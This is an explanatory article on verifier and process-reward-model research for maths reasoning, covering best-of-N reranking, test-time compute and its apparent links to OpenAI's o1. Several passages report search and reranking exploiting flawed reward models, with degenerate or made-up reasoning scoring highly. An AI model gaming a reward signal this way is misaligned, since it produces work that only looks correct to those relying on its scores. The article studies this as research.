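# Influence of Kosaraju's verifier and process reward research on later reasoning models

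## What did the verifier and process reward papers do and find?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The same model often gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so researchers have looked for ways to tell correct attempts from incorrect ones. One way is to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution written by the first model, the generator, is correct. A verifier can learn from final results alone (outcome supervision) or from feedback on each step (process supervision). Teams at DeepMind and OpenAI came to different conclusions in 2022 and 2023 about how much this choice matters.

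Vineet Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe shared first authorship of *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which twelve OpenAI researchers trained verifiers on school arithmetic. *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared outcome and process supervision. Kosaraju, Cobbe, Hunter Lightman and Yura Burda were its four primary authors, out of ten. OpenAI released the paper in May 2023 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2024.

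### Choosing among a hundred answers

Language models write a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the models of 2021 could not go back to fix mistakes, so one early error usually made the rest of the solution wrong. The standard remedy was finetuning, or further training on worked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues first measured how well this worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Extending the trend in their results, they estimated that a finetuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of grade school problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They admitted that this extrapolation was naive, but it led them to look for a method that improved faster.

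The team built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems, to run the tests, using 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Human contractors wrote the problems, each with a solution in ordinary sentences that takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. The team discouraged repeated templates so that a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar form. Other workers then solved every problem again. In a final check on a smaller set, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

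The verifier procedure has four steps:

1. Finetune a GPT-3 model on the training solutions for two epochs, that is, two passes through the data. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem. Label a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, and incorrect if not.
3. Train a verifier, itself a language model with a small extra output, for one epoch on these solutions. After every token it gives a probability that the solution is correct.
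4. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

The last step is best-of-N reranking, with N set at 100. Researchers now call this kind of verifier an outcome reward model (ORM) because its labels depend only on the final answer. The generator's training was kept short because more epochs made its samples more alike, even though its single best guess kept improving. The verifier can select a correct answer only if the samples include one.

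The verifier gives a score after every token, but it isn't trained on grades for individual steps. Every token in a solution has the same target, correct or incorrect, so the data doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. Cobbe and colleagues still found that this version ended up ahead of a verifier that scored only the finished solution and soon began to overfit (memorise its training examples). They guessed that having to predict the result at every token pushes the verifier towards judging the reasoning.

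On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a finetuned 175-billion-parameter model, so adding the verifier helped roughly as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The smaller system generated 100 solutions for each one from the larger model, which offset part of the reduction in computation from its smaller size by increasing test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question. In its 2021 announcement, OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

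The method did not help with little training data. Cobbe and colleagues again blamed overfitting, because a verifier trained on few problems learns their answers before it learns to recognize sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and a small verifier remained useful even with a much larger generator. The team suspected that verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work closely.

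The labels were also flawed, because a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as correct in the training set. Still, in one of the team's hand-picked examples, a verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct answer and a faulty explanation.

Cobbe and colleagues credited two precursors for the idea of sampling many outputs and ranking them. Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, built a game in which a person and a language model take turns adding sentences to a story. People chose the best of ten continuations, and the researchers trained a ranking model on those choices to select the system's next line. The concurrent *Generate & Rank*, by Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021), was closer to Cobbe and colleagues' work because it ranked solutions to maths word problems. Its candidates were bare expressions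 such as 25 × 12 / 20, each labelled by whether it computed to the right number. Accuracy on Math23K, a Chinese dataset, rose from a previous best of 78.4% to 85.4%, but part of the gain came from a better base model, which scored 80.8% without the ranker.

The OpenAI work differed from that of Shen and colleagues in using full sentences, showing how the benefit grew with more training data, and keeping the generator and verifier separate. Cobbe and colleagues separated the models to stop the generator from overfitting, while Shen and colleagues trained them jointly and measured a gain of 2.2 points from doing so.

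### The first comparison of outcomes and steps

Right answers can hide bad reasoning, and one way to address this is to grade the reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested this at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One problem asked how many face masks a character uses in two days if he changes masks twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that the character "goes out 6 face masks every day". An outcome label still counts the solution as correct because the final answer, 12, is right.

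They trained their ORM with the 2021 method and also trained a process reward model (PRM), which learns from a label on each step. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, if it had one. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning the data, the researchers had labels for 1,560 solutions, with 9,856 steps in total.

The two reward models performed about equally well. When selecting from 96 samples per problem, the ORM had a final-answer error rate of 14.8% and the PRM 14.1%. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer without a verifier, had an error rate of 22.3%. Uesato and colleagues also checked solutions with correct final answers for reasoning errors. They found errors in 11.4% of the solutions from majority voting, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but the raters disagreed too often for the difference between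 the ORM and PRM to mean much.

An ORM trained without step labels selected sound reasoning almost as well as the PRM. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason in its predictions, which agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. For simple arithmetic, recognising a good step may be easier to learn than working out the final answer internally, so training on outcome labels may produce something close to a step grader. The researchers cautioned that this might be specific to the domain.

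### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They finetuned their large models from a version of GPT-4 that had been trained only to predict the next token, without human feedback. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of high school competition questions.

Human labellers read sampled solutions and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or valid but unhelpful. This work takes expertise, and Lightman (2023) recalled in a July talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted something like a better-paid teaching assistant's job. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To reach 12,000 problems,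 the team moved 4,500 questions from MATH's test set into the training data, which left 500 for evaluation.

The team had labellers stop at the first error in each solution, partly to compare outcome and process supervision fairly. For a correct solution, both then show that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both show that a mistake exists, and process supervision adds only its location. Labels on later steps would have widened the PRM's advantage. Stopping at the first error also kept the labelling effort similar for both methods, because a person without an answer key must find the first mistake to know that a solution is wrong.

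The team mostly gave labellers convincing wrong solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but which ended in the wrong result, because a reward model learns little from obvious mistakes. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. In the main phase of collection, the researchers repeated this selection over ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. They later estimated, in an experiment with smaller models, that choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling uniform samples. Lightman described the resulting performance curve as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

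The PRM predicts, at the end of each step, whether the step is correct. To rank whole solutions the team needed one number for each, and they used the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the PRM scores the steps of a four-step solution at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the product is about 0.90. If it scores the steps of another at 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, the product is about 0.28, even though the average is still about 0.8. One doubtful step is enough to give a whole solution a low score, which suits mathematics, where one false step can invalidate everything built on it. The product also shrinks with length. Twenty steps at 0.98 each multiply out to about 0.67, so a long solution needs higher step scores to match a short one.

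### The results, and what complicated them

For the main test the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems. The team also collected questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams and from the AMC 10 and 12, two American mathematics competitions. These exams came out after the model's pretraining data, so it could not have seen them, whereas some MATH problems circulate online. For the exams each method chose among 100 solutions. The percentages solved were:

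| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM scored highest on every exam and overall. The ORM scored below simple voting on all three AP subjects, and its small overall lead over voting came entirely from the AMC questions. The subject scores are based on few problems, though, and the PRM's lead over voting in AP Physics amounts to two questions.

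Lightman and colleagues did not treat the large-scale result as a clean comparison of process and outcome supervision, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM's solutions were selected to favor convincing wrong answers, and only about 14% of them reached the correct answer. The ORM was trained on 100 uniform samples per problem, a set roughly ten times larger. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would have been no fairer, because so few were correct, and training it on a mixture of those solutions and uniform samples did not improve it. The outcome labels also complicated the comparison, because some solutions labeled correct contained bad reasoning. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in outcome supervision itself or only in checking answers automatically.

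Collecting new human labels to separate these effects would have cost too much. The researchers instead used the large PRM as a substitute labeller for small models, which had about 200 times less pretraining compute behind them. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and gave identical sets of solutions three kinds of label:

- a judgment from the large PRM on each step;
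- a single verdict from the large PRM on the whole solution;
- a single verdict from checking the final answer.

They then trained a series of small reward models with each kind of supervision. Because the solutions were the same, any difference in the results had to come from the supervision.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of final-answer checking, so false positives explained part of the original gap but not all of it. For the rest, the team pointed to the difficulty of credit assignment. Most sampled solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so the label "incorrect" carries little information, and an ORM has to infer which step was wrong. Lightman suggested in the talk that a lot more data might close that part of the gap. One weakness of the design is that the labels came from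 a large PRM, whose step judgments may be easier for a small PRM to imitate than people's.

The small-scale experiment also suggested to the team why DeepMind had found the two methods about equal. A little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision pulled ahead as the number of labelled solutions grew. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, against 75,000 in PRM800K, so they may have had too few for process supervision to pull ahead. This explanation fits both teams' results, but it may be incomplete because the teams also used different problems. The DeepMind team had found that GSM8K is easy enough for outcome labels to teach an ORM to recognise good steps. On harder problems like those in MATH, it is more difficult to tell which step caused a wrong answer. Neither team collected a large set of human step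 labels on GSM8K, which would have separated the effect of more labels from that of harder problems.

### A fixed generator

In both OpenAI papers, the researchers kept the generator fixed while they evaluated the reward models. The 2021 team had finetuned its generator for two epochs. The 2023 team had finetuned its generator for one epoch on sampled solutions with correct answers, only so that it would put each step on its own line. After that, every improvement came from choosing better among the generator's samples. Neither team trained the generator against the reward model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and adjusts to get higher rewards. Lightman and colleagues called such training a natural next step but deliberately left it out. In the July 2023 talk, Lightman still considered how the step labels could help a model write better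 solutions in the first place an open question.

In the paper's experiments, OpenAI used the step labels only to train the reward model. The accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also presents the method as a way to train models directly towards reasoning that people endorse, which OpenAI counted as a safety benefit.

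In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had already trained the generator itself with expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning that samples many attempts, finetunes the generator on those the reward model scores highest, and repeats. The version with the PRM picked the best candidate at each step, and the version with the ORM picked the best complete solution. After reranking, 12.9% of final answers were wrong with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM.

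## How did reranking many answers feed into the idea of test-time compute?

Best-of-N reranking uses extra test-time compute to get better answers. Cobbe and colleagues examined this in a section of their 2021 paper titled "Test Time Compute". With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose as they increased the number of samples per problem to 400, then fell beyond that. They suspected that a larger search also finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit. They used 100 samples by default because that captured most of the improvement with modest compute.

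Choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved results further. With 100 samples, it was best to count only the top three to five solutions, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30.

Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that their PRM's lead over the ORM and majority voting kept widening as N grew to 1,860. The 2021 verifier had started to get worse at a much smaller N, although the models and problems were different. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores made no noticeable difference.

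### Why more samples can hurt

A toy example shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose a generator solves a problem 20% of the time. The chance that N independent samples include a right answer is 1 − 0.8^N, or about 89% for ten samples. Suppose the verifier ranks right answers above wrong ones, except that one wrong answer in 1,000 outranks every right one. Since 80% of samples are wrong, each sample has a 0.08% chance of being one of these misleading answers.

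| Samples | Right answer present | Misleading answer present | Verifier picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 89% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | about 100% | 8% | 92% |
| 400 | about 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 3,200 | about 100% | 92% | 8% |

After about 25 samples, drawing more adds almost no benefit, while the risk of drawing a misleading answer keeps growing. Voting helps in this example because a set of 3,200 samples contains only two or three misleading answers on average. These rank highest, but right answers fill the rest of the top 30 and win the vote. The real decline is less steep than in the example because real verifiers make errors of every size, and make more of them on some problems than on others.

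Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in reward models that predict which answers people prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then had a small model pick the best of n answers and checked how the gold model scored the choice. The gold score rose with n at first and later fell. It followed the formula:

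R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the generator's usual output. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 3.6 at n = 100 to 10 at n = 60,000. The score peaks when d reaches α/(2β).

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which allowed more search before answer quality declined. More training data also helped. The researchers thought the decline came mainly from selecting answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

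Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, with M preference comparisons as training data and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K passes log M, searching harder therefore helps little unless the reward model gets more data. The law closely fitted their experiments, including those with best-of-N.

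A verifier can also fail when the task changes. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a test in which a model made 128 reasoning attempts per question and had to answer from retrieved documents. Two existing PRMs, one trained for mathematics, got sharply worse at best-of-N as the number of candidates grew. Their scores reflected whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether the documents supported it, so plausible but made-up reasoning often scored highly. A PRM trained for the task remained stable.

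### Best-of-N outside mathematics

Kosaraju also contributed to the code for *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021), which used best-of-N on questions without a checkable answer. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. People compared pairs of answers, and about 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train a reward model. The researchers then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. They described this as a way to optimise against the reward model without further training, using more computation at inference time instead.

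For the largest model, people preferred the top-ranked of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model instead of reranking, the figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods added little to reranking alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for reranking's advantage, including that a model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites and then evaluate what it found.

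They also asked how to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more samples. Some reranking was usually worthwhile, "but not too much". The efficient combinations were 4 samples for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion and 64 for one with 175 billion.

Six of the twelve people who wrote the verifier paper also worked on WebGPT, but the WebGPT paper does not cite it and instead follows earlier OpenAI work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. Gao and colleagues took their method of estimating best-of-n scores from WebGPT. They do not cite the verifier paper either, though two of them, Schulman and Hilton, co-wrote it. Reranking therefore fed into the idea of test-time compute through at least two lines of work at OpenAI, one of which was the verifier paper.

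### Spending the computation where it helps

Snell, Lee and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind cited both of Kosaraju's papers for best-of-N with a learned verifier in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), and treated the method as the standard baseline. They also followed the 2023 paper in searching with a PRM, in dividing MATH into training and test problems, and in measuring a problem's difficulty by how often the model itself solves it.

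Snell and colleagues found PRM800K's step labels "largely ineffective" for their generator, a version of Google's PaLM 2, because even best-of-N easily exploited a PRM trained on them. They suspected this was because PaLM 2's solutions differed from the GPT-4 solutions that people had labelled. They instead trained a new PRM on automatic labels, estimating how good each step was by continuing the solution from there many times.

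A PRM can also guide a solution as the generator writes it. In beam search, the generator writes several candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the generator continues only from the highest-scoring ones. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, for example, the search keeps 4 of 16 partial solutions, samples 4 continuations of each, and repeats.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with few samples, but its advantage shrank and often reversed as the number of samples grew towards 256. The searches had begun to exploit the process reward model, producing some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that were only one or two steps long. A search that looked several steps ahead before scoring usually did worse with the same amount of compute.

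The best method depended on a problem's difficulty, which the researchers divided into five levels. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples, such as 16 instead of 64. This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem that the team used to estimate difficulty.

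Snell and colleagues then compared a small model that used extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger that gave a single answer. To make the comparison fair, they matched the total computation for pretraining and answering. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can therefore multiply its computation at inference by:

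M + 3(M − 1) × (pretraining tokens ÷ inference tokens)

For M = 14, this comes to about 258 times if the model will generate 0.16 tokens for every pretraining token, but only about 16 times if it will generate 22, so a heavily used model has much less compute available for extra samples.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or when the expected use was light, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest problems or under heavy use. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of computation cannot be exchanged one for one. Their comparison gave the small model an advantage because it sorted problems by difficulty using the correct answers, which a deployed system would not have.

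*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports more dramatic results from the same approach, with a 1-billion-parameter model beating a 405-billion-parameter one on the 500 MATH problems. The best strategy again depended on the problem's difficulty, and also on the generator and the PRM.

Researchers still credit the two OpenAI papers for this line of work. *FUSE* (2026), which combines several verifiers, cites both papers and WebGPT for best-of-N. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) says outcome and process reward models "established this pattern" of scoring sampled solutions, and cites both papers along with Uesato and colleagues.

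### Many answers or one long chain

Best-of-N and majority voting are forms of parallel sampling, in which the generator writes each answer independently. A model can also use its computation sequentially, on one long chain of thought in which later steps build on or correct earlier ones.

Snell and colleagues tested an early version of the sequential approach by finetuning a model to revise its own answers. Revising in sequence narrowly beat sampling the same number of answers in parallel. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the revisions.

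Reasoning models made the difference between the two approaches much larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, compares it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one answer and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64. R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. DeepSeek argued that independent samples cannot build on each other, so a model that cannot backtrack keeps sampling solutions that may well be wrong. Voting still raised R1's score to 86.7%, because a long chain sometimes gets stuck on a mistaken approach that a fresh attempt avoids.

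These figures provide little evidence about learned verifiers, because majority voting does not use one. Voting succeeds only when the right answer is the most common, while a verifier can pick out a single right answer among 64, so a good verifier might have scored above 13.4% on GPT-4o's samples. At least one of R1's 64 answers was right on 90.0% of the questions, so a perfect verifier would have gotten only one more question right than voting did.

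Parallel sampling also has a speed advantage, because a computer can write many answers at once. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a longer chain of reasoning used fewer tokens, but voting over parallel answers could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

### Reranking the answers of reasoning models

A verifier often has more room to improve a reasoning model's results than it had with R1 on AIME. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a test with 80 answers to each of 120 competition questions. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, produced at least one right answer to 91.67% of the questions, but the best selection method that did not need the answer key, a simple vote, got 78.33%, or 16 fewer questions.

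Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, tried to close a gap of this kind at NVIDIA. They sampled 64 answers to each of 256 competition problems from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and compared several ways of choosing among them:

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 68.4 |
| Trained ORM with 72 billion parameters | 66.8 |
| QwQ judging each solution separately | 69.1 |
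| QwQ comparing solutions, one run | 72.1 |
| QwQ comparing solutions, vote over eight runs | 73.4 |
| At least one of the 64 answers right | 85.2 |

The ORM, a descendant of the 2021 verifier, did worse than voting. Toshniwal and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between its training data and QwQ's solutions, as Snell and colleagues had with PRM800K. The best results came from having QwQ reason about summaries of 16 solutions at a time, choose one from each group, and then choose among the four winners. This was also a better use of computation than sampling more answers. Sampling 16 answers and then running 16 comparisons solved 71.9% of the problems, compared with 68.0% for a vote over 32 answers. With a newer version of R1, the gain appeared only with eight or more answers.

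PRMs have had similar trouble. According to *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), reranking answers from QwQ-32B and R1 with a separate PRM gave no gain over majority voting. Having QwQ score its own solutions raised its AIME 2024 result from 86.7% to 90.0% with 32 samples, a difference of only one question. Self-assessment looked less promising in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where having one model rate each candidate from 0 to 10 captured almost none of the possible improvement over voting. Agreement among different models did better.

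A verifier can add little when most of the sampled answers are already right. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting was nearly perfect on such problems. Overall, a learned verifier cut selection errors from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. On GSM8K, it barely beat voting (76.5% against 75.4%) and did slightly worse on the problems where most answers were right.

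## What links this research to OpenAI's o1?

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, about fifteen months after *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The company has disclosed little about how it trained the model, so the evidence for the influence of Kosaraju's two papers on o1 is uneven. The names of the people who built o1 and a general description of its training are public. Researchers on the project have shared recollections in talks and podcasts, and outsiders have guessed at the rest.

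### The people

OpenAI published credits for o1 that name 21 "foundational contributors" to its reasoning research. Kosaraju, Cobbe and Lightman are among them, as is Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had co-written the 2023 paper. Three more authors of the 2021 paper appear under leadership, with Jerry Tworek as overall lead. In total the credits include ten people who wrote one or both papers:

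| Heading in the o1 credits | Authors of the 2021 paper | Authors of the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational contributors | Kosaraju, Cobbe | Kosaraju, Cobbe, Lightman, Sutskever |
| Leadership | Tworek, Kaiser, Chen | |
| Contributors | Bavarian | Baker |
| Supporting leadership | Hesse | |

Jonathan Uesato, first author of DeepMind's 2022 comparison of outcome and process feedback, is also credited on o1, but for testing it for dangerous capabilities.

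The credits show that people who knew verifiers and PRMs well helped to build o1, but not which methods the team used. The names are listed alphabetically, without each person's role, and the same 21 include people who brought other ideas. Jason Wei had led work at Google on chain-of-thought prompting, which uses examples to get a model to write out its reasoning. Noam Brown had worked on poker programs and arrived wanting language models to think for longer before they answer.

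### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking. On MATH, o1 solved 94.8% of problems with one attempt at each, compared with the 78.2% that reranking with a process reward model had reached in 2023. By then, OpenAI considered MATH and GSM8K too easy to distinguish the leading models.

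OpenAI (2024) described the training in similar terms that December in the system card, the safety report for the full version of o1. It said the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Neither account of the training mentions a PRM, a search among alternative steps while the model answers, or what the reinforcement learning rewarded. These omissions prove little, because OpenAI may have withheld details to protect its competitive advantage, which was one of the reasons it gave for hiding o1's raw chain of thought from users.

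One result in the launch post closely resembles the earlier papers. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per question and 83% with a majority vote over 64. It reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 samples and re-ranked them "with a learned scoring function", which is best-of-N reranking with a verifier. OpenAI did not disclose whether it trained the scorer on final answers or on steps, so the scorer could have been an ORM, a PRM or something else. Some of the gain over voting may also have come from having 1,000 samples instead of 64.

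OpenAI used a learned scorer again at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the procedure. After training o1 further on programming, the team had the model generate 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and write test inputs. It then grouped programs that gave identical outputs on those inputs. Each program's score combined the learned scorer's rating with its results on the public tests and on the model's own tests. The team ranked the groups by average score, less a penalty for each submission already made from the group.

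This system, called o1-ioi, scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, against an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. On simulated contests from the website Codeforces, OpenAI measured how much the selection strategy added:

| System | How it chose solutions | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | No added selection strategy | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | Rejected any that failed the public tests | 2092 |
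| o1-ioi | Full strategy, including the learned scorer | 2214 |
| o3, early version | No hand-built strategy | 2724 |

The simple filter produced 285 of the 407 points that o1-ioi gained from selection. The remaining 122 came from the combination of the learned scorer, the grouping and the model-written tests.

OpenAI dropped most of these methods for o3, o1's successor. On the same IOI problems, a later version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that used the most test-time compute. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, which is part of a verifier's job. For example, it would write a slow but reliable program and compare its outputs with those of a faster one.

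The comparison is limited because OpenAI had trained o3 for longer and, for the IOI test, on newer data, and because a learned scorer might also have improved o3's results. Still, OpenAI got better results by training a generator to check its own work than by building an elaborate system to choose among the previous model's answers.

### What the researchers recall

In the July 2023 talk, Lightman described working on MathGen, a team tasked with making language models better at hard reasoning problems. Lightman began the history of the field with the 2021 verifier and presented the PRM as a way to get more out of the same idea. This is first-hand evidence that the two papers are linked.

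A PRM built from GPT-4 could already point out mistakes that GPT-4 still made, but the next step was less clear. When a listener asked about synthetic data, Lightman said the important problem was how to use a big model to improve itself. Lightman was already experimenting with this but thought nobody had conclusive findings yet.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) dates the turning point to mid-2023 and a reinforcement learning project called RLSlow. He writes that its results were the first to make the researchers confident that they could scale the training of reasoning models and so get pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. RLSlow and the PRM paper came within months of each other at OpenAI, but this doesn't show that either drew on the other.

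Ashvin Nair, a core contributor to o1, gave a compatible account in December 2025. According to the Latent Space podcast episode *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, the reasoning team began with about a dozen people and later grew to more than 300. The show's summary traces o1 to Sutskever and Pachocki's conviction that reinforcement learning would work, and to small prototypes that reasoned about mathematics with surprising accuracy.

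Lightman returned to the subject in a 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman and colleagues had built "various different bespoke systems" for mathematics, but then a model trained with the new method scored higher on the maths tests than any of them. Its chains of thought were also different: when the model got stuck, it would detect this, step back and look for another path. Lightman had not expected this from a model that predicts one token after another.

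Brown remembered many discussions about how to produce this backtracking. When the researchers tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline, it began to backtrack and correct itself with almost no further help.

Lightman did not name the bespoke systems. Reranking with a PRM was probably one of them, since it was the maths work Lightman had published the year before. If so, the new method outperformed the 2023 approach in OpenAI's own tests, and the PRM may have mattered more as a result to beat than as a component of o1. The team may also have reused what it had learned about grading solutions when it designed the new training, but the interview does not establish how the PRM influenced o1.

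Brown talked about reasoning in terms of verification. In some problems, such as Sudoku, a correct solution is much easier to recognise than to find, and Brown called this the "generator verifier gap". Science and mathematics have many such problems, which Brown thought was a big part of why o1 did well there. The interviewer asked whether the method changed for problems that are harder to verify. Lightman did not answer the question and instead talked about what OpenAI could learn from releasing the model.

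Another line of work at OpenAI began with prompting. In the October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, three of o1's foundational contributors described the model and its background (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, 2024). Giambattista Parascandolo, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, showed slides from that time. In one problem, a shop sells 29 7-kilogram bags of potatoes and then another 17, and GPT-3 had to find the total weight. It answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When prompted to think first, it multiplied each number of bags by seven and reached the right total, 322 kilograms.

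Prompting of this kind was unreliable, and the models could not keep it up for long. Training on human examples was also difficult because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo recalled that many researchers hoped a model could develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, as o1 eventually did. In this account, o1 solved the problem of producing a long and dependable chain of thought, whereas the verifier papers had started from the problem of choosing among short ones.

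MathGen still existed after o1. Alexander Wei, another core contributor to o1, told Scientific American about being on the MathGen team when it began preparing a model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the core group had three people and built on the work of colleagues in reinforcement learning and other areas.

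Olympiad problems call for proofs, and checking a final answer against a key can't show that a proof is sound. In 2023, Lightman told a mathematician that process supervision suited proofs for this reason, but that people qualified to grade Olympiad solutions would be expensive and hard to find. A way to judge the reasoning itself would have been useful to Wei's group, but that is an inference from the task and doesn't show that the group used a PRM.

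### Guesses about the hidden method

Public speculation started in November 2023, when news leaked during a leadership crisis at OpenAI of a project called Q* and a model that could solve certain mathematical problems given vast computing resources. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, came to think that Q* had used tree search, a family of methods that includes beam search, to find valuable chains of reasoning for training.

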